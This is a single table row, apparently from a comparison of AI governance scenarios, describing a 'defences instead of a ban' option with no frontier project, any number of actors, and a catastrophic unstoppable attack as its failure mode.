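| Defences instead of a ban | No frontier project | Any number | Defences keep up with new dangers | One catastrophic attack that nobody can stop |
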